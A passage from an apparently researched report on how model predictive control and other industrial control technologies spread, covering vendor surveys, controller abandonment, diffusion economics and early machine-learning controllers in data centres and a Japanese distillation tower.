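Choosing the penalty λ is harder than it looks from the formula. In an example from *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015), engineers had to change λ tenfold to alter the character of the response, and plausible values ran from 10 to 1,000.

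MPC is more useful when several inputs affect several outputs and some of them reach their limits. With one valve and one temperature, a well-tuned PID controller could do about as well. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine on which steam in two dryer sections controls the paper's moisture at two points. When the second steam supply reaches its maximum, separate PID loops keep the moisture on target at the first point but not at the second. An MPC controller overdries the paper slightly at the first point to bring it closer to target at the second. Large controllers make these trade-offs among hundreds of variables. In 1999 the software company AspenTech reported a controller with 283 inputs and 603 outputs at a chemical plant.

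### What steadier control is worth

Suppose a unit makes more product at higher temperatures, but its metal must stay below 500°C. If the temperature varies with a standard deviation of 4°C and the operators want a margin of two standard deviations, they set the average at 492°C. If MPC halves the variation, they can raise the average to 496°C with the same risk of crossing the limit. The plant earns money from the extra product for as long as the controller runs.

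*Implementing advanced process control for refineries* (Howes and colleagues, 2014) puts the typical increase in average production at 2% to 10%, after better PID tuning and MPC have cut process swings by a factor of three to ten. *Control in the Process Industries* (Craig, Aldrich and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a list from one major vendor that gives gains of 3% to 5% in throughput and similar savings in fuel. These figures come from people who install such systems, and some of the gain comes from repairing valves and retuning PID loops before the MPC controller starts. Even so, a gain of a few per cent is worth a lot of money on a unit that processes thousands of tonnes a day.

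*Perspectives on Industrial Reactor Control 2* (Schnelle and Richards, 2012) describes reactors at the chemical company DuPont that earn most when they run just short of the point where the protection system shuts them down. Operators were reluctant to run there because a shutdown is expensive.

### An earlier method that plants ignored

Control theorists had a method for optimizing many variables together more than ten years before Shell did. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which Rudolf Kalman and others developed around 1960, also minimizes a sum of squared deviations. It estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, then multiplies that estimate by fixed gains to get the inputs. Engineers can calculate the gains in advance, so the computer has very little to do while the system runs.

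LQG spread quickly in fields such as aerospace. Qin and Badgwell cite an estimate that it may have thousands of applications, but conclude that it had little impact on process plants. The first reason they cite is that LQG does not account for limits. Its fixed gains produce a command for 2 units of fuel whether or not the valve can supply them. This matters in process plants because a unit's most profitable operating point usually lies where several limits meet.

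The need for an accurate model was another obstacle. Aerospace engineers can derive one for an aircraft from the laws of motion, but every process unit is different, its behaviour changes as the catalyst ages, and modelling its physics and chemistry from first principles seldom justified the cost. Some operating goals were also hard to express as a weighted sum of squares. Finally, the engineers and instrument technicians who ran the plants had either never encountered LQG or thought it impractical. Qin and Badgwell suspect that this mattered most.

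Much of this explanation comes from papers by the engineers who developed MPC, who had reason to stress LQG's faults. The point about limits is the most convincing, because the main technical difference between the two methods is that MPC includes limits in its calculation.

LQG had one theoretical advantage, a proof that it would keep the system stable if the model was perfect. According to Nikolaou, a chemical engineer at the University of Houston, plants were using MPC successfully almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous stability proof for MPC with constraints. Plants could probably accept this because the PID loops underneath kept running if someone switched MPC off. Fly-by-wire airliners have no such fallback, and regulators asked for far more evidence.

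### From Shell's first controller to 4,600 applications

A French group described its control system, IDCOM, in 1976. It ran on a refinery distillation column, a power plant's steam generator and a PVC plant, and earned about $150,000 a year on the refinery column. Shell's engineers, working separately, presented their method, dynamic matrix control, at a conference in 1979. By 1980 they had finished four applications on catalytic crackers and had two more under way. Shell's 1983 version wrote the process limits into the optimization as a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that commercial software could solve reliably.

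Qin and Badgwell asked vendors how many model predictive control applications they had completed, first in 1995 and again from mid-1999. The totals were about 2,200 and just over 4,600. A table in *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002) breaks down the second total by industry. It covers the 4,542 applications that used linear models and leaves out 93 that used nonlinear ones.

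| Industry | Applications, 1999 | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| Refining | 1,985 | 67% |
| Petrochemicals | 550 | 19% |
| Chemicals | 144 | 5% |
| Pulp and paper | 68 | 2% |
| All others | 194 | 7% |
| Unclassified | 1,601 | – |

Two vendors account for 1,495 of the unclassified applications. One was Shell's marketing company, whose work was probably concentrated in refining and petrochemicals. The other was Adersa, a French company that embedded controllers in other companies' equipment. The true share for refining could therefore be well above or below 67%.

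The reported totals imply a doubling time of a little under four years, but the second survey covered more vendors. Without the vendors that were new to it, the 1999 total falls to about 3,980 and the doubling time rises to about 4.7 years. Qin and Badgwell also give the gap between the surveys as four years in one place and five in another. A five-year gap would add roughly a year to either estimate.

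The four-year growth rates imply a 10–90 time of 24 years for all vendors and 30 for the original ones. These estimates assume adoption was far below its ceiling, which was probably no longer true in refining. Applications grew from one in 1973 to 2,200 in 1995, about 11 doublings, or one every two years. The four-year rates are about half that average, so growth had already slowed. If it slowed because refineries were running out of profitable units, the early-growth formula overstates the 10–90 time.

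The totals lack a common definition and a denominator, and they leave out in-house work. That omission matters especially for MPC, because Shell had invented its version in-house and other large companies were doing their own installations. By the time the final paper appeared, Badgwell, one of the two compilers, had joined AspenTech, the largest vendor in the survey.

### What later surveys measured

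No later worldwide count seems to have replaced the 1999 one. Craig and colleagues mention a major vendor with more than 1,000 MPC installations, but AspenTech had already reported 1,833 linear applications in 1999, so their figure does not update the count. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) still used the 1999 survey for the number of applications.

The evidence from after 1999 is mostly engineers' judgements. Darby and Nikolaou (2012), in *MPC: Current practice and challenges*, call linear MPC the technology of choice for process control problems with several interacting variables and limits. Schnelle and Richards list ten kinds of DuPont reactor that ran under MPC and report that none had done so 25 years earlier. Their list is good evidence that MPC had spread to chemical plants, but it can't show what share of reactors used MPC, because they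 chose the ten as examples of reactors that did.

Samad and colleagues report a 2018 survey of an industry committee at the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). Of the 77 members, 66 replied, and 62% of them rated MPC's current impact as high. IFAC (2019) adds that 11% rated it low or nil. For PID control, 91% rated the impact high and 0% rated it low or nil. For the future, 85% predicted that MPC would have a high impact.

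The 62% measures how important members judged MPC to be, not how widely it was used, and many members knew little about its use outside their own field. Among members from aerospace, 64% rated its impact as high, although Samad and colleagues note that commercial aircraft still flew with PID loops whose settings change with flight conditions. The share was 59% among members from the process industries, where MPC was a standard tool.

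MPC looks much less common when measured by its share of controllers. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) reports that most controllers in the chemical industry are still PID controllers. That would be true even if every plant had MPC. Desborough and Miller, of Honeywell, put the number of regulatory controllers in a refinery, chemical plant or paper mill at 500 to 5,000, while the oil company Saudi Aramco had just over 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities in 2015, or about five per facility. At a site with five MPC controllers and 1,000 PID loops, MPC would make up only about 0.5% of controllers, even if those five determined the setpoints that mattered most to the site's profit.

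### Controllers that plants switch off

The most detailed figures on what happens after installation come from Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, an article by the chief technical officer of Matrikon. It puts average uptime at 86% in a survey by Shell and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. It also divides MPC applications into four groups:

- 25% fail within months of starting up.
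- 40% fail within about three years, for lack of support and monitoring.
- 25% keep working with reduced benefits.
- 10% deliver growing benefits because engineers support and monitor them.

By this account, 65% of controllers have failed after three years, which is hard to reconcile with average uptime of about 80%. The uptime studies may have covered only controllers still in service, or companies with unusually good support. The article also says that plants often restart failed controllers, and often start a new project much like the original within five years. Matrikon sold monitoring software, and the article gives no data behind the four groups, so the uptime figures deserve more weight.

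If the four groups were right, at most about 2,600 of the 4,600 applications in the 1999 total would still have been running, not counting any that plants had restarted. The repeat projects would also inflate the total, because vendors could report a second application on a unit that already had one.

Later evidence supports the general picture but doesn't settle the share. Forbes and colleagues cite a Japanese survey published in 2010 in which 33% of MPC users named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem. *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing*, a web article by the engineering company Mipac, attributes to the consultancy McKinsey a finding that some industrial companies have activated or properly optimized fewer than 10% of their advanced control systems. That figure cannot serve as an industry average because it is second-hand, applies only to "some"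 companies and combines controllers that are off with those that only need tuning.

Controllers deteriorate because the plant changes while the model stays the same. A fouled heat exchanger, a sticking valve, a new feedstock or a change in the market can make the model's predictions wrong. For example, a controller tuned to maximize output when the plant could sell everything it made may behave badly when demand falls and the goal becomes minimizing cost, because it then runs against different limits.

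Operators also turn off controllers they do not understand. On the paper machine, an operator accustomed to separate loops could easily take the deliberate overdrying for a mistake. AIChE's *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations*, a 2013 conference abstract, describes cases where operators unfairly blamed advanced control for an incident and disabled it, and eventually nobody remembered it was there. Saudi Aramco got clearly better use from its controllers at sites where operators had basic MPC training and talked regularly with the engineers. The problem has persisted through several generations of software. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (2026), an engineer at Dow, discussing the AI advisers that vendors now attach to MPC, says that operators are obliged to turn off anything they cannot explain.

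Some operators leave the controller on but set the upper and lower limits on an input almost equal, so that the controller can barely move it. Practitioners call this pinching. The controller still counts as running in uptime records, though it earns almost nothing. A plant could report 90% uptime while its operators run most of the unit by hand.

Engineers have wanted MPC that corrects its own model since at least the 1990s. Qin and Badgwell found only two self-adjusting products on the market in 1999 and expected little change without a theoretical breakthrough. Vendors have since automated much of the plant testing, but in 2015 engineers still had to check new models before using them. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) presents a method that detects when a controller's performance has degraded and adapts the controller, and demonstrates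 the method on a simulated district heating network.

### Why refineries led and other plants lagged

An MPC project takes about as much engineering effort for a small unit as for a large one. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou (2009), in *MPC: Current Practice and Challenges*, write that testing the plant and building the model often take more than half of the project's time. Engineers have to move every input the controller will use far enough for the effect to stand out from the noise, while trying to keep the product within specification. At a Saudi Aramco refinery, testing with newer software that moved seven inputs at once still took about four days, though the original test took much longer. After a major change to the process, engineers have to repeat at least part of the work.

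Whether a controller pays for itself depends on the scale of the unit. According to the Oil & Gas Journal article, a controller for a crude oil distillation unit costs several hundred thousand dollars and pays for itself in the first year. Suppose a controller costs $300,000 and raises a unit's annual margin by 3%. If that margin is $50 million, payback takes about ten weeks. If it is $2 million, payback takes five years, not counting upkeep, and the controller may not last that long.

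Craig and colleagues attribute the large impact of advanced control in refining and petrochemicals to thin margins, which make small gains matter more. They note that oil platforms use less of it because their priority is throughput. Regulation was the obstacle for drug makers. For many years they had to recertify a process if they changed how they controlled it, so their production methods were effectively locked once regulators had approved them.

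Many chemical processes are smaller and harder to measure than refinery units. DuPont's controllers typically had no more than five inputs and seven outputs, and some reactors depended on laboratory samples that arrived after long delays. Schnelle and Richards call process control staff at the plants an increasingly critical bottleneck, and DuPont used only two MPC vendors, partly to avoid installing more than it could support. Engineers who maintain MPC must understand both the process and the control mathematics, and Forbes and colleagues describe such people as increasingly rare. A plant can lose the use of a working controller when experienced staff leave.

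Outside the process industries, MPC loses the advantage of being tuned to a single plant. *An Industry Perspective on MPC in Large Volumes Applications* (Di Cairano, 2012) contrasts chemical plants, which are expensive and slow, with cars and factory machines, which are cheaper and respond faster. For these products, one design has to work in many copies. A refinery can retune a poor controller on site, but a carmaker may have to recall the vehicles.

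A single industry can overcome these barriers quickly. Craig and colleagues report that a few highly successful, well-publicized installations were enough to make advanced control standard in cement. The 1999 survey had no separate category for cement, but by 2011, they report, model-based systems had produced significant savings at more than 300 cement installations worldwide.

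## The five speeds compared, and what explains them

Fly-by-wire took about 29 years to reach half of the world's jet flights. It is the only one of the five technologies whose records show when adoption passed the halfway point. For the others, the records give an upper limit at best. A dash in the table means that the surviving figures are not enough to fill that cell. Microprocessor relays have their own row because, unlike most SCADA equipment, they act without human approval.

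| Technology | First installation | First dated share | Latest dated share | Unit counted | Quality of evidence | Time to half of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 1969 | 32% (1988) | 30% (1993) | American plants with 20 or more staff, five industries | Good, though one PLC counts as much as a hundred | Under 19 years if the ceiling was about 32%; otherwise not reached by 1993 |
| DCS | 1975 | – | – | – | Weak: makers' behaviour, shipments, recollections | – |
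| SCADA control centres | Late 1960s | – | Almost all (2008) | American and Canadian utilities with over 25,000 customers | Fair: 145 utilities, one date | Under about 40 years |
| Microprocessor relays | About 1979 | 20% (2008) | About 42% (2012) | Relays at the utilities interviewed | Weak: small samples that changed | Over 33 years |
| Fly-by-wire | 1988 | 6% (1995) | 59% (2025) | Jet flights worldwide | Good: yearly counts | About 29 years |
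| MPC | 1973 | – | Almost all (2009) | Refineries with any MPC | Weak: one magazine article | Under 36 years, refineries only |

The DCS has two recorded milestones, the changeovers in new plants and in existing Japanese plants, but no adoption shares. If each changeover came near the halfway point of adoption, the DCS took 7 to 15 years to get there.

These figures are too loose to rank the five technologies. MPC took at most 36 years to reach half of refineries, but it could have taken 15 or 35. The units also make some technologies appear to have spread faster. A refinery with a single MPC controller counts in full, while an airline with a single A320 adds only that aircraft's flights to the fly-by-wire share.

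### Profit and imitation

Economists have looked for the causes of such differences in larger samples. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tracked how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve innovations. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020), a review of this literature, reports that the industries were coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads, and that the data covered only the larger firms. Half of the firms had adopted the fastest innovation after 0.9 years and the slowest after 15 years, and the average was 7.8 years.

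Mansfield first fitted a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to each innovation's spread and estimated the curve's steepness, b. He then related b to the innovation's profitability and cost. He measured profitability as the payback period that firms in the industry normally demanded, divided by the payback period they reported for the innovation, and cost as the initial investment relative to the firms' assets. Costlier innovations spread more slowly, and each increase of 1 in the profitability ratio raised b by 0.53.

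If firms demand payback within three years and an innovation pays back in two, its profitability is 1.5. If b is 0.25, the 10–90 time is about 18 years. If the same innovation paid back in a year and a half, its profitability would be 2, b would be about 0.52, and the 10–90 time would fall to about 8.5 years.

The equation fitted with a correlation of 0.997, but it used six constants to fit twelve points. The coefficients also shifted when Mansfield left out the tin can, which spread fastest. All twelve innovations eventually reached every firm, so the result does not cover a technology that levels off at a third of plants, as the PLC seems to have done.

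Nobody has comparable payback figures for the five control technologies, so Mansfield's calculation cannot be repeated on them. The rough evidence partly supports his finding. MPC pays for itself fastest on large refinery units, and refineries adopted it most widely. Feeder automation doesn't fit, because the median utility still had not automated any feeders even though a vendor put the payback at under three years.

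One reason may be that owners often don't work out the gain. In the 1987 survey by Kelley and Brooks, two-thirds of the plants without programmable machine tools thought the payback period was too long. But of the firms that had bought none in the previous five years, fewer than a third had ever considered it. Gains are also harder to see in some uses. A refinery can measure extra output within weeks, while a utility may wait years for the fault that shows whether a new relay was worth buying.

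Mansfield's innovations look much faster than fly-by-wire or digital relays partly because he counted a firm as an adopter as soon as it first used the new method. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, describes a later study in which Mansfield followed 30 randomly chosen railroads as they changed to diesel locomotives. Over 70% took more than eight years to finish, and 10% took more than 14. If a typical firm spreads its purchases evenly over eight years, half of the equipment has changed about four years after half of the firms have started, which would raise Mansfield's average from 7.8 years to about 12.

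### The date of invention

Newer technologies may also spread faster because they were invented later. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter delays for newer technologies.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries. They inferred when each technology arrived in a country from the shape of that country's usage curve, and kept the 57% of estimates that were plausible and precise enough. The average lag was 41 years, ranging from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 for steam and motor ships. The lag was about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. Differences between technologies, taken alone, explained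 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 28%.

Part of this acceleration comes from the method. The 4G data end in 2023, so a network technology introduced in 2009 could not have shown a lag of more than 14 years, while ships could have shown one of up to two centuries. The lag also ends when a technology arrives in a country, long before half of its potential users have it, and none of the five control technologies is among the 31. The five show no sign of spreading faster over time. Fly-by-wire, the newest, took longer to reach half of flights than the PLC took to reach its plateau two decades earlier.

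### Replacing old equipment or adding to it

Utilities allow a fairly clean comparison because the same companies bought both kinds of equipment. The number of phasor measurement units, which they added to the grid without removing anything, grew tenfold in under five years. Microprocessor relays, which replace working relays, were still a minority of relays after 33 years. But the grid needed fewer than two thousand phasor units, and federal grants paid for part of the increase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding equipment rather than replacing it.

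Other cases weaken the idea that additions spread faster than replacements. Plants added the first process computers alongside their analog panels, and after 18 years about a quarter of American refineries had one. The DCS replaced the panel, and in new plants the switch took about 7 years. MPC runs on top of an existing DCS, yet vendors' counts from the 1990s implied a 10–90 time of 24 to 30 years. An addition saves the owner the cost of removing the old equipment but leaves two systems to maintain.

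New construction adopted the new technology first wherever the records distinguish it from existing equipment. All-new airliner designs had switched to fly-by-wire within 7 years, about 22 years before half of flights used it. New process plants switched to the DCS several years before existing ones.

However, Dunne found only a weak link in Census data between a plant's age and its use of new technologies. In 1988, among plants with at least 500 employees, 81% of those over 30 years old used numerically controlled machine tools, compared with 59% of those less than five years old. For computers on the factory floor, the figures were 69% for the older plants and 70% for the newer ones. Dunne cautions that old plants that failed to modernize may have closed, which would make the survivors look more modern than their generation was. Even so, a building's age probably matters little when its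 owner can replace one machine at a time. Airlines, by contrast, generally get new flight controls only by buying a whole new aircraft.

Electric motors fall between these two cases. They supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1919. The economic historian Paul David explained that many early users replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger savings came when firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which was easiest in a new building.

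### How much delay comes from long equipment life

If aircraft last 25 years and every buyer switches at once, half of a fleet of constant size is new after 12.5 years, and a growing fleet reaches that point sooner. Airbus's count of flights rose by about 2.7% a year between 1995 and 2025. At that rate, and assuming that old and new aircraft fly equally often, half of all flights would have been on new aircraft after about 10.5 years.

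Fly-by-wire took 29 years, so service life accounts for a little over a third of the wait. The rest is due to airlines continuing to buy aircraft with conventional controls. Relays seem to follow the same pattern, because utilities apparently kept buying electromechanical ones for years after 1979.

According to Stokey, Mansfield tested this cause by adding a measure of how durable the old equipment was. The measure had the expected sign but was not statistically significant. His sample of twelve innovations is too small for that result to rule out an effect. In the five control cases, service life helps predict how long the changeover takes once buyers stop ordering the old kind, but not when they will stop.

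### Certification, subsidy and requirements

Certification delayed the A320 by less than four years. Every all-new airliner design since the Boeing 777 has used fly-by-wire, so certification evidently did not deter manufacturers from adopting it. Certification may have slowed adoption indirectly by making an updated 737 more attractive than a new design, but the flight records cannot show how much that mattered to Boeing.

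Drug manufacturing, with its long-standing recertification rules, gives stronger evidence than aviation that approval can hold back a control technology. An aircraft maker gets approval for a type and spreads the cost over thousands of aircraft, while a drug maker had to pay for approval again for each process it changed and benefited only from that process.

The 2009 grid subsidies had visible effects on technologies that needed only a small number of devices, such as phasor units, but they reached few of the country's substations.

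Military contracts are the nearest thing to a mandate in the factory data. According to Little and Triest, defence contractors were generally required to use many of the technologies in the Census survey, partly to spread them through industry. Between 1988 and 1993, plants that made products to military specifications added about 18% more of these technologies than otherwise similar plants. Dunne found that defence contractors were more likely than other plants to use numerically controlled tools but less likely to use simple robots. These differences are modest compared with the effect of the rule on catalytic converters, which put them in most new American cars within about a year. No rule that strong applied to any of the five control technologies.

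### Skills and contacts

Some firms have no one who can judge a new technology or make it work. Kelley and Brooks tested how much outside contacts make up for this. They compared 761 American plants that all used machine tools, and estimated how the chance of having at least one programmable machine tool varied with wages, size, computer use and sources of information. Programmable machine tools are a different technology from the PLC.

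Outside contacts made a large difference to small companies. If a company had fewer than 20 employees, relied on brochures and got no technical help from its customers, its estimated chance of using a programmable tool was 18%. If instead its managers went to trade association meetings, dealt with sales representatives, talked with engineers elsewhere and had customers who shared technical information, the chance was 65%. For companies with 500 or more employees, the estimates were 94% and 99%.

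The survey recorded plants' contacts and machines at the same time, so some plants may have joined trade associations because they already owned the tools. Informal conversation with engineers at other firms had no clear effect on adoption by itself. This result is a problem for simple imitation models, in which firms learn mainly by hearing about their neighbours' experience.

Little and Triest used the Census surveys of 6,214 plants to test whether neighbours influenced adoption. Where nearby plants had used 10% more advanced technologies in 1988, a plant added about 2.3% more over the next five years. The figure fell to 1.9% after allowing for the plant's size and industry, and to about 1% after allowing for local education and similar conditions. These estimates rely on remembered adoption dates, which often disagreed with what the same plants had reported in 1988. When Little and Triest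 repeated the analysis on 2,228 plants that had answered both surveys, the link with neighbours was stronger.

Kelley and Brooks found that company size mattered much more for adoption than the number of machine tools in the plant, while Little and Triest found that plant size mattered and company size had little effect. The difference may come from their samples, since Little and Triest's Census data left out plants with fewer than 20 employees, where a small company's lack of resources would show most.

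Little and Triest found that plants in areas with more high-school graduates adopted computer-aided design and factory networks sooner, but for PLCs the link with schooling was too weak to distinguish from zero. This fits the inventors' account that ladder diagrams let existing electricians do the work. The evidence is indirect, because the schooling figures describe an area's adults, not a plant's staff, and Little and Triest suggest that newer systems were already replacing PLCs.

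At the other extreme, MPC depends on engineers who understand both the process and the mathematics. Refineries adopted MPC despite a shortage of these engineers, but the shortage limited how many controllers stayed in service. Dunne's results suggest that expertise mattered in factories too. Plants whose parent companies had spent more on research relative to sales in 1974 were more likely to use computer-aided design 14 years later. The estimated chance rose from 70% with no research spending to 80% with spending one standard deviation above the average.

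### Older methods that improve

A new technology has to compete with improved versions of the old one. Metcalfe argues that every study of diffusion should include this "sailing ship effect", in which the makers of an established technology improve it once a rival appears. The 737 is the obvious example here, since airlines could buy an improved jet without changing how its controls worked. Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* calls fly-by-wire "the industry standard", but does not list the 737 among the aircraft that have it.

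Analog controllers improved too, and lost anyway. Even with a screen-based display, a plant still needed a separate instrument for nearly every loop.

The old method can also survive because it stays cheap. Stokey describes a study by Manuelli and Seshadri of why American farmers were so slow to buy tractors. Tractors went on sale in 1910, and their price, adjusted for quality, fell fastest before 1920, when hardly anyone bought one. Adoption then rose steadily until 1960. Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation is that horses needed more labour than tractors, so they became more expensive to keep when farm wages, roughly flat until the mid-1930s, rose sharply. A model based on these costs reproduced the adoption curve well.

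Kelley and Brooks found a similar pattern in machining. A plant that paid machinists about $20 an hour, twice the average, had roughly a two-in-three chance of using programmable tools, while a plant that paid $5 had less than a three-in-ten chance. They could not separate the effect of wages on adoption from the effect of adoption on wages. They also argue that small firms can survive for years with outdated machines by holding down pay and postponing investment.

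### More explanations than cases

The last table lists where each technology stands on five of the possible causes. "None recorded" means that the sources mention none, though there may have been some.

| Possible cause | PLC | DCS | SCADA | Fly-by-wire | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces equipment or adds to it | Replaces | Replaces | Mostly adds | Replaces | Adds |
| Can go into an existing plant or vehicle | Yes, machine by machine | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
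| Who needs new skills | Few people | Some plant staff | – | Mainly the manufacturer | The plant, permanently |
| Outside approval | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | For each aircraft type | For each process, in drug making |
| Improved older rival | Wired electronic logic | Analog panels with screens | None recorded | The updated 737 | Better-tuned PID loops |

Five cases are too few to show how much each of these causes matters, especially since only one case has a measured time to half adoption. Mansfield, by comparison, had twelve complete adoption curves and tested two main variables.

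The possible causes of slow adoption are hardest to separate for fly-by-wire. It needs a new aircraft, regulators have to approve each type, and its main rival is still in production. These causes may also be linked, since the expense of designing and certifying a new aircraft is a reason to keep updating an old one. No other technology in the group needs new equipment without also needing approval, so we cannot tell from the five cases whether the need for equipment or the need for approval matters more.

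Refineries combine large units, thin margins and staff who understand process control, and any of these could explain why they adopted MPC first. Visible success may also matter, since MPC became standard in the cement industry after a few well-publicized installations. However, nobody recorded what share of cement plants had it at any date, so we don't know how fast it spread there.

Comparisons within one industry are more informative, because many conditions stay the same. Process plants bought central computers slowly in the 1960s and the DCS quickly around 1980. They were controlling the same kinds of loop both times, so cautious owners and long-lived equipment cannot by themselves explain the slow first wave. The DCS reduced both the cost of backup and the damage from a single failure. Both advantages arrived in the same product, so the records don't show how much each contributed.

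## Machine learning in closed-loop control so far

Machine learning has run industrial equipment in closed loop since the 1990s, but at few known sites. By 1999, vendors had reported 49 controllers that used neural networks, about 1% of all the model predictive controllers they counted. In 2018 Google announced that a neural-network system was directly controlling the cooling at several of its data centres. Since 2022 a learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation tower in Japan. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built or bought these systems, which have more reason to announce a launch than a withdrawal.

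### Where advice ends and control begins

An installation counts as closed-loop machine learning if a model that learned from data changes setpoints or actuators and no person approves each change. Yokogawa (2022), in a report on a plant trial, separates AI that only advises operators from two kinds that act on their own. On the water tank, those two would look like this:

- A learned setpoint optimizer raises the target level to 2.2 metres, and the existing PID loop moves the valve.
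- A learned controller sets the valve to 60% open, with no PID loop in between.

As with the first process computers, the loop below keeps running if the optimizer stops, but someone has to take over the valve if the learned controller stops.

The word "learned" also needs a narrow definition. Engineers fit the models in ordinary MPC to plant data, so a loose definition of machine learning would include most of the 4,600 MPC applications in the 1999 survey. A narrower one covers neural networks, which are flexible formulas with many adjustable constants, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, often in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually favours the actions that earn the highest total.

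### Neural networks inside MPC

The 1999 survey by Qin and Badgwell included 93 MPC applications with nonlinear models, in which the effect of a valve can change with operating conditions. Of these, 49 used neural networks (43 from Pavilion Technologies and 6 from AspenTech), which is 1.1% of all the MPC applications in the survey. Another 36, from Continental Controls, used polynomials, and the other 8 used equations from physics and chemistry. All of these figures come from the vendors.

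Nearly half of the 93 applications with nonlinear models were in chemicals and polymers, whereas refining had the most applications with linear models. Vendors were selling nonlinear models mainly where linear ones worked poorly.

Pavilion split the model into two parts. A neural network, trained on the plant's historical records, predicted where each output would settle for a given set of inputs. A simple linear model, fitted to a plant test, described how the output moved from one settled value to the next. The engineers needed tests only for this movement, because years of records contain plenty of information about settled operation.

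Neural networks can be unreliable outside the range of their training data. In the common type that Qin and Badgwell describe, the predicted effect of an input falls towards zero there. The furnace's temperature, for example, eventually rises 4°C for each unit of fuel. If the network predicts a rise of only 0.1°C per unit, a controller that needs to raise the temperature by 8°C will add 80 units of fuel instead of 2, unless a limit stops it. AspenTech's product calculated a confidence index while it ran and, when the index was low, gradually turned off the neural network and relied on the linear part of the model.

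These controllers usually chose setpoints for PID loops. Qin and Badgwell expected the use of nonlinear MPC to keep growing where linear models worked poorly, but without a later count, the growth from the earlier count of 49 is unknown.

Neural networks had been choosing setpoints in working plants for more than 20 years when Yokogawa (2023) described its Japanese project as the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. That claim, based on a search by the research firm IoT Analytics, may be correct, but it covers only one learning method that acts on valves.

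### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to apply each recommendation, and the cooling systems used about 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators then asked for automation because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

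In the direct version, software collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chooses the one with the lowest predicted use among those that meet its safety limits. The data centre's local control system checks the choice against its own limits before applying it. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, which returns the data centre to the older rules.

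Gamble and Gao report savings in energy per unit of cooling of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. Google had confined the automatic system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, which may be why it saved less than the advisory system. The 30% is a comparison with past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of it.

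Luo, Paduraru and colleagues then ran controlled tests in two commercial cooling plants with the building-equipment company Trane, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They alternated day by day between the learned system and Trane's existing rules, so that both faced similar weather. The learned system saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. Luo and colleagues call its outputs "recommendations", but the building's control system carried them out automatically after its own safety checks, so the tests were closed-loop.

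Their system is a learned optimizer that allows for its own uncertainty. Every five minutes it generates 100,000 possible actions, each a combination of 12 setpoints and on-off choices. Several neural networks, trained from different random starting points, predict the results of each action. The average of their predictions is μ, and the standard deviation σ measures how much the predictions differ. The system then makes two calculations.

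1. It discards an action if μ + ασ exceeds a limit, where α sets the degree of caution. Suppose α is 1 and water leaving the chillers must stay below 7.5°C. An action with a predicted peak of 7.2°C and a standard deviation of 0.4°C scores 7.6 and fails, although the average prediction is within the limit.
2. Among the actions that remain, it chooses the one with the lowest μ + ασ for energy. If one action should use 400 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 30, and another 410 with a standard deviation of 5, the scores are 430 and 415, and the second wins.

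On a random share of steps, the system instead scores energy as μ − ασ, which favours uncertain actions and so gives the networks data on settings that the plant rarely uses. In the example, the first action now scores 370 and the second 405. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day. Daily retraining could help with the ageing models that lead plants to switch off MPC, but the trial was too short to show whether it works for years.

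*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these tests as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It leaves out Google's data centres because public evidence had not established that their controller used reinforcement learning rather than ordinary prediction. Luo and colleagues, who include Google and DeepMind staff, describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Whether or not Google's system used reinforcement learning, it belongs in a count of machine learning because learned neural networks chose the actions.

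### Two valves on a tower in Yokkaichi

The best-documented learned controller that drives valves is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker whose business belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. A distillation tower there separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves affect the liquid level in the tower and how much of its heat comes from waste heat instead of steam. Rain or snow could quickly upset the balance.

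Staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced control, according to interviews in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, nearly 100 times a day. In 2020 Yokogawa proposed a trial of a reinforcement-learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, and Japan's industry ministry subsidized the project. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, based on a 2026 talk by the ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura, describes how the team moved towards direct control.

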